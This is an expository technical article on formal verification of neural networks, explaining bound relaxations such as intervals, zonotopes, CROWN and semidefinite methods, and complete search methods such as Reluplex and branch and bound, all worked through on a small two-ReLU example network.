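# How far formal verification of neural networks scales: from small piecewise-linear networks to language models

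## What a verifier is asked to prove

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Testing checks only a sample of inputs, whereas a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, has to account for the whole set. Much of the interest in verification goes back to the discovery that pixel changes too slight for a person to notice could change the answer of an otherwise accurate image classifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that a network cannot learn to resist such changes from its data alone, because the data does not include the altered images. Someone therefore has to write down the requirement and check that the network meets it.

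Sampling can check only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a requirement of this kind covers. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible brightness levels. If each number may stay the same or move one level up or down, a single picture has up to 3^3,072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark that calls for proofs over sets of this size, one set per picture.

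### ReLU networks as patchworks

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a non-linear function to each result. In the networks that verifiers handle best, that function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters, and the verifier treats them as fixed.

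A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand:

- x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1;
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2;
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2);
- the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off, and the list of these states is the activation pattern. An "on" ReLU copies its input and an "off" ReLU outputs zero, so once the pattern is fixed, y is a linear function of the inputs. Here the lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the diagonals of the square of allowed inputs, so the four patterns correspond to four triangles.

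| z1 | z2 | Part of the square | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right-hand triangle | 2·x1 | 2, along the right edge |
| on | off | top triangle | x1 + x2 | 2, at the corner (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom triangle | x1 − x2 | 2, at the corner (1, −1) |
| off | off | left-hand triangle | 0 | 0 |

A linear formula on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner, so evaluating it at the three corners gives the maximum for each row. The true maximum is 2. Since the triangles cover the square, the property holds at every one of its infinitely many points, by a margin of 0.5.

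Every ReLU network divides its inputs in this way. The inputs that share an activation pattern form a region with flat sides. The network is linear on that region, so finding its largest output there is a routine linear programming problem. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe how depth can bend the boundaries between regions. A ReLU in the first layer switches along a straight line (or, with more inputs, a flat plane), but the switching line of a later ReLU can bend wherever it crosses that of an earlier one.

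Two neighbouring activation patterns can give the same formula, in which case their activation regions merge into one linear piece, possibly an oddly shaped one. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Its example network, with two inputs and six ReLUs, has seven, five, four or three regions depending on the definition. Verifiers mostly work with activation patterns, because each pattern comes with an explicit list of inequalities that a solver can use.

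Listing the patterns works well for two ReLUs, but m ReLUs can have up to 2^m patterns. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that form the field's oldest benchmark have 300 ReLUs each, so each network can have up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, since most of the patterns don't occur for any input. In the six-ReLU illustration, only seven of 64 occur. For a single layer of m ReLUs on n inputs, with weights in general position, the exact count is the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to n. When m is much larger than n, this is roughly m^n / n!. Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound of the same form on the average count for deep networks with random weights, and in their experiments on handwritten digits the number of regions changed little during training. With 300 ReLUs and five inputs, the formula gives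 about 20 billion, which is still large but far below 10^90. The count is this much lower only when there are few inputs, however. An image has thousands, and once the inputs outnumber the ReLUs, the bound returns to 2^m. Stargalla and colleagues proved that even counting the regions exactly is intractable in general for networks with one hidden layer. Practical verifiers therefore either bound the output without listing cases or split into cases only where they must.

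### Local, global and relational properties

In the notation of Cordeiro and colleagues, a property consists of a condition P that defines the allowed inputs and a condition Q that defines the acceptable outputs. A verifier must decide whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x, where f is the network. For the two-ReLU network, P is the square and Q is y ≤ 2.5. In practice both conditions are usually linear, with P setting lower and upper limits on each input and Q comparing outputs. When the network and both conditions are piecewise linear, an algorithm can answer the question exactly, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, but it is not guaranteed to do so quickly.

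In VNN-LIB, the standard language for these queries, a query describes a violation of the required property rather than the property itself. "Satisfiable" therefore means that a counterexample exists, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

The most studied property is local robustness. Given an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph, and a distance ε, the network must give the same answer for every input whose values each differ from the original's by at most ε. A verifier can restate this as a single inequality: the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class must be above zero for all these inputs. The proof covers only inputs within ε of that photograph, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

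Users would presumably prefer a guarantee for every input the network will receive in use. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that for most tasks nobody has a precise mathematical description of the realistic inputs, so specifications instead cover small regions around known examples.

When the inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, the property can be global, meaning it covers the whole input space. The two-ReLU property is global, and so are the properties in cersyve, a benchmark in the 2026 competition. The cersyve properties concern safety certificates for control systems and must hold in every state within the stated limits.

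A relational property compares two runs, or two networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with global robustness, a relational property over the whole input space: for any two inputs x and x′ that differ by at most ε in each coordinate, the outputs must differ by at most δ. The two-ReLU network meets this condition with δ = 2ε. Within each triangle, changing both coordinates by up to ε changes y by at most 2ε. The same bound holds across triangles, because the straight path from x to x′ splits into segments that each lie in one triangle, and the changes in y along them add up to at most 2ε. Monotonicity is also relational (raising x1 never lowers y, as the table's formulas show), as is the requirement that a compressed or retrained network stay close to the original.

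Relational questions take more computation because the verifier must reason about two inputs at once, and it typically works on two copies of the network. Tools were also slow to support these questions. The first version of VNN-LIB could describe only one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge the copies into a single artificial network first. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. It also lets users specify that two networks are identical or share a structure, so that a solver can apply what it deduces about one copy to the other.

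### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier receives a network, a property and a time limit, and returns a proof that the property holds, a counterexample, or "unknown". An "unknown" verdict gives no information about the property. It may mean that time ran out, or that the method's bounds were too loose to decide. *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that still gives some information about the search when it exhausts its budget, by returning the region where its upper and lower bounds are furthest apart.

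A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it once. This check matters because many verifiers replace the network with a simpler, larger set that contains everything the network can compute, and the real network may never produce a violation found in that set. Fukuda and colleagues call such violations false alarms.

There is no such quick check for a verdict of "proved", so trusting it depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Neither quality implies the other, and neither is much use alone. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. Going through all the activation patterns is both sound and complete, but it may take longer than a human lifetime unless the network is small.

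Failing to find a counterexample does not prove a property. Suppose the property for the two-ReLU network were y ≤ 1.99, which is false. The violating inputs fill about 1/400 of the square, so a hundred random tests would miss them all more than three-quarters of the time. An adversarial attack searches more effectively. It starts from random points and repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that moves the output fastest toward a violation, and on this example it would succeed almost immediately.

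But attacks can also fail, and in *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks to make them fail. They trained each network to give wrong answers at chosen points while withstanding attacks everywhere else. This produced 26 networks with a total of 206 known counterexamples. The team kept only counterexamples that survived an attack with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, followed by a second suite of attacks. The networks were small, with 10 to 75 inputs. In the two the team examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly, which helps explain why the attacks missed them.

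The distinction can be unclear in practice. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports that a property holds if the range it found contains no violation. Its developers accurately describe such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". They are unsound because the range it finds lies inside the true range, and the part it missed may contain a violation.

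It also matters which network a proof is about. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step when it runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore distinguishes the theoretical network from the deployed one. In Roy and colleagues' query language, a solver may now ignore the rounding only if the query's author explicitly permits it.

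### Three separate scales

Reports that verification has "scaled" to some number of parameters leave out how large a set of inputs the proof covers and what the property means to people who use the system. Three benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe show how weakly network size, input coverage and practical meaning can be related.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input set | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
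| VGGNet16 | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values | The label stays the same |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000 to 67 million | The whole square from −2 to 2 in two inputs | The output stays on one side of a randomly chosen number |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state, within limits, of a control system with two to six state variables | The safety certificate is valid |

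For the largest network, the verifier is asked to prove a property of the inputs around one photograph. TLLVerifyBench combines large networks with a global input set, but its networks have a special structure known to permit fast verification, and its random thresholds have no meaning outside the benchmark. The condition an engineer would most want to rely on is posed for networks with a few thousand parameters.

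Verification difficulty depends on how network size and input set interact, which is partly why a parameter count misleads. If x1 in the two-ReLU network ranges only from 0.5 to 1, and x2 only from −0.2 to 0.2, then z1 and z2 are always positive and only one activation pattern remains. A ReLU that can be either active or inactive over the input set is called an unstable neuron, and unstable neurons multiply the cases to check. A very large network with a tiny input set may have few of them, but widening the set can make the same network infeasible to verify. Size still matters, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks beyond a few million neurons as difficult to verify in practice.

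Verifying a larger network or a larger set of inputs does not make the proven property more meaningful. A faster solver can handle a larger ε or a deeper network, but it cannot turn "the label stays the same near this photograph" into "the car does not hit pedestrians". A useful guarantee about a large language model would have to cover billions of parameters and inputs as varied as the conversations people have with it. It would also have to prove a condition such as "gives no help with building a weapon", which no one has written as an inequality on the outputs. It is harder to tell whether any method can improve on all three at once than whether verifiers are getting faster.

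## Incomplete verifiers: bounding a network without listing its cases

A verifier can prove a property without finding the network's exact maximum. For the two-ReLU network, whose true maximum is 2, a proof that y never exceeds 2.3 is enough to establish y ≤ 2.5. To find such a bound, incomplete verifiers replace each ReLU with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every possible input-output pair of the ReLU. They then compute the largest network output that the relaxations allow.

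Researchers developed most of these relaxations between 2018 and 2022, and verifiers in 2026 still use them. The relaxations differ mainly in how much information they keep about dependencies between neurons.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, starting from the inputs and working forward. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper limit and each negative weight by its input's lower limit, then adds the constant. To get the lower limit, it swaps which input limits it uses. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

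In the example, z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and intervals give y ≤ 4. For y to reach 4, z1 and z2 would both have to equal 2, which would require x2 to be 1 and −1 at once. Intervals can't rule this out because they don't record which inputs a number came from.

This error occurs even without ReLUs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the same four weights with no ReLUs. The sum z1 + z2 is then exactly 2·x1, which is at most 2, but intervals again give 4. Each further layer with these weights doubles the width of the intervals, whereas the true range doubles only every second layer, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. In general, interval widths over k layers grow like ρ^k, where ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue)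 of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Training can limit this growth, which is one reason intervals are still used.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope records how numbers are related, which intervals do not. It describes each number as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1, and different numbers can share noise terms. In the example, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. Weighted sums stay exact, so z1 + z2 is 2·ε1 because ε2 cancels.

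No such formula matches an unstable ReLU exactly. The verifier therefore encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l) and adds a new noise term for the position between them:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where μ = −λl/2.

With l = −2 and u = 2, λ and μ both equal 1/2. Adding the two ReLUs gives y = x1 + 1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound worsens from 0 to −1. A verifier can compute the bounds with both methods and keep the better upper bound and the better lower bound.

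A stable ReLU needs no new noise term. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same small network with inputs between 0 and 1, where z1 is never negative and only the second ReLU adds a term. Each layer has to transform every noise term accumulated so far, so the amount of computation rises with the number of unstable neurons.

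Shared noise terms also help verify relational properties. Athavale and colleagues used a common set of noise terms to track two runs of a network and the difference between them. This let them prove a form of global robustness for networks with up to 500 ReLUs, while the best earlier tool had reached 15.

### The triangle

The band between two parallel lines is larger than it needs to be. If a is the output of an unstable ReLU with input z, the smallest convex set that contains all the pairs (z, a) is a triangle with three sides:

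- a ≥ 0;
- a ≥ z;
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality keeps a on or below the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. In the example it becomes a ≤ z/2 + 1 for each ReLU. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which does not prove y ≤ 2.5. At the point (1, 0), for instance, both ReLUs output 1, but their triangles allow up to 1.5 each.

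Since the triangle's sides are straight, a linear programming solver can find the largest output that all the triangles in a network jointly allow. But each triangle depends on l and u, and finding their best values takes two more linear programs per neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, did this for a range of image classifiers to learn whether earlier, faster methods had produced much looser bounds by solving the relaxation only approximately. The computation took more than 22 CPU-years.

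The answer was no. The exact solution certified distances ε only slightly larger than an approximate method had already certified. Attacks, meanwhile, found wrong answers only at distances 1.5 to 5 times larger. The true threshold lies somewhere in that gap, and better solving of the same relaxation barely narrowed it. The triangle is the best possible convex relaxation of one ReLU, so any large improvement had to come from elsewhere. (Later theorems set firmer limits on relaxations of this kind.)

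### Linear bound propagation

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which needs no solver. It keeps one upper line and one lower line for each unstable ReLU. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards:

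1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each ReLU's input with the weighted sum that produces it from the layer before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative, and read off the value.

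In the example, step 2 gives y ≤ z1/2 + z2/2 + 2, step 3 turns this into y ≤ x1 + 2, and step 5 gives y ≤ 3. The verifier puts in numbers only at the end, so x2 has already cancelled, and this is the main advantage over intervals.

A lower bound uses the opposite lines, so it depends on α. If both ReLUs have the same slope, y ≥ α·z1 + α·z2 = 2α·x1, whose smallest value is −2α. Setting α to 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. Setting it to 1/2, which makes the two lines parallel as in a zonotope, gives −1, and setting it to 1 gives −2. Zhang and colleagues chose α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In this example their rule picks 1, which gives the loosest of these bounds. On their larger ReLU networks, it still certified distances 19 to 26 percent greater than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that kept the lines parallel.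 DeepPoly, published in 2019, also allows lines that aren't parallel and propagates bounds in much the same way.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a verifier can optimise α instead of fixing it by rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method now known as α-CROWN, which adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. For given values of l and u, the best slopes yield the same bound as the linear program built from triangles. But the slopes also affect l and u in later layers, and α-CROWN optimises those limits too, so its final bound can be tighter than that of a linear program whose triangles stay fixed. In the example, no slope can bring the upper bound below 3, because the output weights are positive and the upper bound never uses the lower lines.

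To obtain l and u for a hidden neuron, CROWN treats that neuron as the output and runs the same backward procedure. The time for m layers of n neurons therefore grows as m²n³, so doubling the width multiplies the work by eight. On one CPU core in 2018, a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons per layer took about 50 seconds per image, and the certified distance averaged 0.0011. If pixel values span a range of 1, as is usual, that distance is less than a third of one brightness level. CROWN was fast, but it did not yet give a useful guarantee for ordinary networks of this size.

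The procedure works for any activation function that fits between two lines, including sigmoid and tanh, which took about 20 percent more computing time in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It also works for the operations in a transformer.

### How the error builds up

A stable ReLU adds no error to a linear bound, because the function is a straight line over its input range. Every neuron is stable on the smaller input set from earlier (x1 from 0.5 to 1, x2 from −0.2 to 0.2), so linear bound propagation gives the exact maximum of 2. Interval bounds give 2.4, which is looser but still enough to prove the property.

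Each unstable ReLU adds an error of up to −ul/(u − l), which is the height of the triangle's top side above z = 0. A neuron with a wider input range can have a smaller maximum error. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) compare a neuron whose input runs from −2 to 18 with one whose input runs from −4 to 4. The maximum error is 1.8 for the first and 2 for the second, though the first range is more than twice as wide.

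These errors are multiplied by the weights on their way to the output, and they add up in a network with thousands of unstable neurons. An error in one layer also widens the limits l and u in the next, which enlarges the triangles there and makes more ReLUs unstable. In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) warn that the total error can grow exponentially with depth when a verifier relaxes each neuron separately. Bound propagation also typically becomes less effective as ε increases, even with the refinements of the past few years, because more neurons become unstable and their relaxations loosen (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*).

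An experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how much the intermediate limits matter. They split networks between two GPUs in a way that forced them to compute some hidden neurons' limits with intervals, and they used CROWN for the rest. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons (256×2), the final bounds matched ordinary CROWN's to within rounding. They were off by up to 5.6 on the 256×4 network and by up to 792 on the 256×6 network. All the bounds remained sound, but those for the 256×6 network were too loose to prove much.

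### Constraints on several neurons at once

In the two-ReLU network, the remaining error comes from relaxing the two neurons separately. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2. For an input between −2 and 2, the triangle's top side replaces |z| with its largest possible value, 2. Doing this for both neurons amounts to assuming that |z1| + |z2| can reach 4. On the square of allowed inputs, however, |z1| + |z2| equals twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it never exceeds 2. Using that fact gives

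y = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2,

which proves y ≤ 2.5 and is in fact the exact maximum. The values that (z1, z2) can really take fill a diamond with half the area of the box that intervals suggest. Chiu and colleagues call the loss from using too large a set "geometric loss". They show that α-CROWN's linear bounds for a ReLU layer are as good as possible over a box, so for a single layer all its looseness comes from the box.

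The k-ReLU method introduced joint constraints of this kind for groups of k neurons, and PRIMA reduced the computation they require. PRIMA first encloses each group's inputs with 3^k − 1 inequalities, which limit every sum and difference of those inputs. For k = 2 there are eight inequalities, and in the example they describe the diamond exactly. The verifier then cuts this shape into pieces on which every ReLU is either on or off. Finally, it computes the convex hull of the pieces (the smallest convex set containing them) in 2k dimensions, one for each input and output.

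Computing the hull takes the most computation. For a whole layer, the amount grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so PRIMA approximates the hulls of overlapping groups of three to five neurons instead. With this method, Müller and colleagues proved robustness for up to 14 percent more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 34 percent more on tanh networks. They also bounded the output of a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

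A verifier can save computation by using joint constraints only where they are likely to help. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) select a small set of neurons with the same rules of thumb that other verifiers use to decide where to split into cases. They added this method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on fully connected digit classifiers. The modified tool solved 49 percent more queries than the original in 17 percent less time.

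### Lipschitz and semidefinite bounds

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. A ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the weight matrices' largest stretch factors is a valid L. In the example, each of the two layers stretches straight-line distances by at most √2, so L = 2. The output y is 0 at the centre of the square, and the farthest points, the corners, are √2 away, so y ≤ 2√2, or about 2.83, across the square.

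This crude bound is tighter than the triangle's 3, and it is tighter still when the input set is round. If x1 and x2 range over a disc of radius 1, the Lipschitz bound is 2, which is exact. Separate triangles give an upper bound of x1 + √2, which reaches 2.41 at x1 = 1. The input set is a disc, or a ball in higher dimensions, when ε limits the straight-line (ℓ2) distance from the original input instead of the change in each coordinate. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, a factor of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

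*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. For input changes bounded in ℓ2 norm, α-CROWN gave a certified accuracy of 2.5 percent, while simply multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave 47.5 percent in almost no time.

Semidefinite relaxations were the traditional way to capture dependence between neurons that separate triangles miss. They use the fact that a = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The solver treats the products of neuron values as new variables and requires the matrix that holds them to be positive semidefinite, a condition that actual products always meet. With n neurons, the matrix has n² entries and solving takes time proportional to about n³, so the method is impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

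SDP-CROWN avoids the large matrix by using the semidefinite relaxation only to derive a formula for tighter linear bounds. The formula adds one parameter per layer to α-CROWN. On the two-ReLU network, it uses the bound z1² + z2² ≤ 4 on the square to give y ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 2.42, which is just enough to prove the property. On the CIFAR-10 network, SDP-CROWN raised certified accuracy to 63.5 percent, taking 73 seconds per image.

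That success depended partly on the benchmark, which used networks trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small. The method's ellipsoids, whose axes must line up with the coordinates, fit ordinary networks badly. In 2026 Chiu and colleagues replaced them with sets that can tilt. On five networks trained without Lipschitz control, this raised certified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

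### Why linear bound propagation became the standard

Going by tightness on the example alone, nobody would pick linear bound propagation:

| Relaxation | Upper bound on y (true maximum 2) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | 3 | One more noise term per unstable ReLU |
| Triangles with a linear programming solver | 3 | The solver, usually on a CPU |
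| Linear bound propagation | 3 | Backward passes made of matrix products |
| Product of Lipschitz constants | 2.83 | One matrix norm per layer |
| SDP-CROWN's formula | 2.41 | As for linear bound propagation, plus one parameter per layer |
| Joint constraint on both ReLUs | 2 | A convex hull per group of neurons |

It runs well on GPUs because the backward pass consists of matrix products and sign checks, the final step has a closed-form solution, and standard deep-learning software can compute the gradients for α. A GPU can also bound many input sets, or many cases of one query, in a single batch. Linear programming solvers mostly run on CPUs, and Li and colleagues judge them impractical for verifiers that process thousands of sub-problems in parallel on a GPU.

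Batching matters because a verifier can make up for a loose bound by splitting the query and bounding each part, as the complete methods do. On a single GPU, Xu and colleagues ran such a search about 30 times faster than a basic version built on linear programs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the leading verifier, reports that one GPU can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The approach has since spread beyond neural networks. *GEAR* (2026), a solver for general non-linear optimisation, accepts a looser bound on each box of inputs so that one GPU step can process thousands of boxes.

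Tighter bounds can be worth computing even when they take longer. For safety properties of physical control systems, *Fit-LRP* (2026) uses linear programming on a CPU to compute the best possible final linear bound. It outperformed GPU-based search on some of the hardest queries because its tighter bounds left far fewer parts of the problem to check.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin bounded a network whose single hidden layer had about a billion weights. The weights occupied 4 gigabytes, but CROWN needed nearly 27 gigabytes for a batch of 2,048 inputs. They could split the weights across two GPUs without changing the bounds, and doing so cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on other wide networks. During a full search, the slopes α took up more memory than the weights. The billion-weight network is comparable to a language model only in storage, because errors can't compound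 across layers when there is only one hidden layer.

The 2026 competition entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe still use nearly all of these ideas. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies on linear bound propagation, as does Bright. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes. NNV, nnenum and n2v use star sets, which resemble zonotopes with extra linear constraints on the noise terms. Vibecheck, which placed second, combines several of these methods. Most entrants add a search over cases, but SuperSimple, which its developer built as a baseline, does not. It looks for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if these all fail. It ran without a GPU and finished ninth of thirteen.

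## Complete verifiers: searching the activation patterns

Linear bound propagation gave the two-ReLU network an upper bound of 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. A complete verifier then picks a ReLU and splits the query into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, so that the ReLU is exactly linear in each. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits again. If it kept splitting, it would eventually reach single activation patterns, each of which a linear program can settle exactly. Most research on these methods since 2017 has tried to settle queries before the splitting reaches that point.

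### Reluplex and Planet

General-purpose solvers could already do this kind of case analysis, but only on tiny networks. A solver that treats each ReLU only as on or off ends up working through the activation patterns one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that even the specialised tools of the time could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

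Reluplex postpones the choice between on and off for each ReLU. It gives each ReLU an input variable z and an output variable a, and at first ignores the constraint a = max(0, z). The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, finds values that satisfy all the other constraints. Reluplex then looks for ReLUs that violate a = max(0, z) and repairs them one at a time.

On the two-ReLU network, Reluplex would search for a violation, y > 2.5. It might start with x1 = x2 = 0 and a1 = a2 = 1.3, which gives y = 2.6 but violates both ReLU constraints. Setting z1 = z2 = 1.3 would repair them but require x1 = 1.3, which lies outside the square. When repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits on a ReLU and tries each state. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) credits this "lazy" treatment with a tenfold increase in the size of network that a verifier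 could handle.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on all 45 of the prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented Planet, which combines a SAT solver with a linear programming solver. The SAT solver, a program for problems with true-or-false variables, chooses states for the ReLUs. Before each new choice, the linear programming solver checks whether the choices so far still allow a violation. For every ReLU that has no state yet, this check uses the triangle relaxation, which the paper also introduced.

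If the linear program has no solution, Planet can discard every pattern that includes those choices. Often only a few of the choices caused the conflict, so Planet looks for a smaller combination that has no solution on its own and excludes it for the rest of the search.

### One 0/1 variable per ReLU

Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to an existing optimiser, which accepts linear constraints and variables restricted to whole numbers. Take an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output a. With a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, four constraints describe it exactly:

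- a ≥ 0;
- a ≥ z;
- a ≤ u·δ;
- a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z this gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then requires z to be at least 0, so the ReLU is on. If δ is 0, the third constraint becomes a ≤ 0, so a is 0 and z can't be positive.

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but tight limits make it much faster to solve. The optimiser starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For a single ReLU, these relaxed constraints describe the triangle. For the two-ReLU network, the limits −2 and 2 give the same bound of 3 as before. The limits −10 and 10 are also valid, but they give 11, and the optimiser has to remove the extra error by fixing δs at 0 or 1. Tight limits also show which ReLUs are stable, and a stable ReLU needs no δ.

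Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, timed this approach on 100 queries about a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of 0/1 variables. Although no query had more than a few hundred of these variables, times ranged from milliseconds to over the 2,500-second limit.

### Star sets

Exact reachability analysis computes the set of all outputs the network can produce, then compares it with the property. It represents sets as stars, which are zonotopes whose noise terms must also satisfy linear inequalities. Stars represent weighted sums exactly, as zonotopes do. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier splits the star along z = 0, leaves the positive part unchanged, and sets a to 0 on the rest.

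In the example, the square becomes two stars after the first ReLU and four after the second, one for each activation pattern. Together their outputs range from 0 to 2. The verifier can check several output conditions against the final stars without repeating the analysis, but the number of stars can double at every unstable ReLU.

Tran and colleagues published the method in 2019, and in 2021 they added a quick zonotope pass to filter out ReLUs that don't need a cut. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) applies this kind of verification to piecewise-linear activations other than ReLU. Some tools save computation by starting with stars larger than the true set and refining them only until the stars no longer overlap the unsafe region or the tool finds a real violation.

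### Branch and bound

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) puts Reluplex, Planet and similar methods into a common framework, in which verifiers differ in how they bound a case and how they choose the next split. For instance, Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but Planet has no rule for deciding which ReLU to split first.

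For a property of the form y ≤ c, the algorithm looks like this:

```
cases ← { the whole input set, with no ReLU fixed }
while cases is not empty:
    if time has run out: return "unknown"
    remove one case C from cases
    U ← a safe upper bound on y over C
    if U ≤ c: continue                  (C is closed)
    x ← a promising input in C
    if y(x) > c: return "refuted" and x
    if C has no unstable ReLU left:
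        find the exact maximum of y over C with a linear program
        if it exceeds c: return "refuted" and the input that attains it
        continue
    choose an unstable ReLU with input z
    add "C and z ≥ 0" and "C and z < 0" to cases
return "proved"
```

On the two-ReLU network with c = 2.5, linear bound propagation gives these results:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Its largest value | Next step |
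|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 < 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | Closed |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | Closed |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | Closed |

Three closed cases cover the square, so the verifier doesn't have to separate the two patterns in which the first ReLU is off. This saves only one pattern out of four, and the verifier had to compute five bounds to do it. But in a network with 300 unstable ReLUs, a case that closes after 20 splits covers up to 2^280 patterns.

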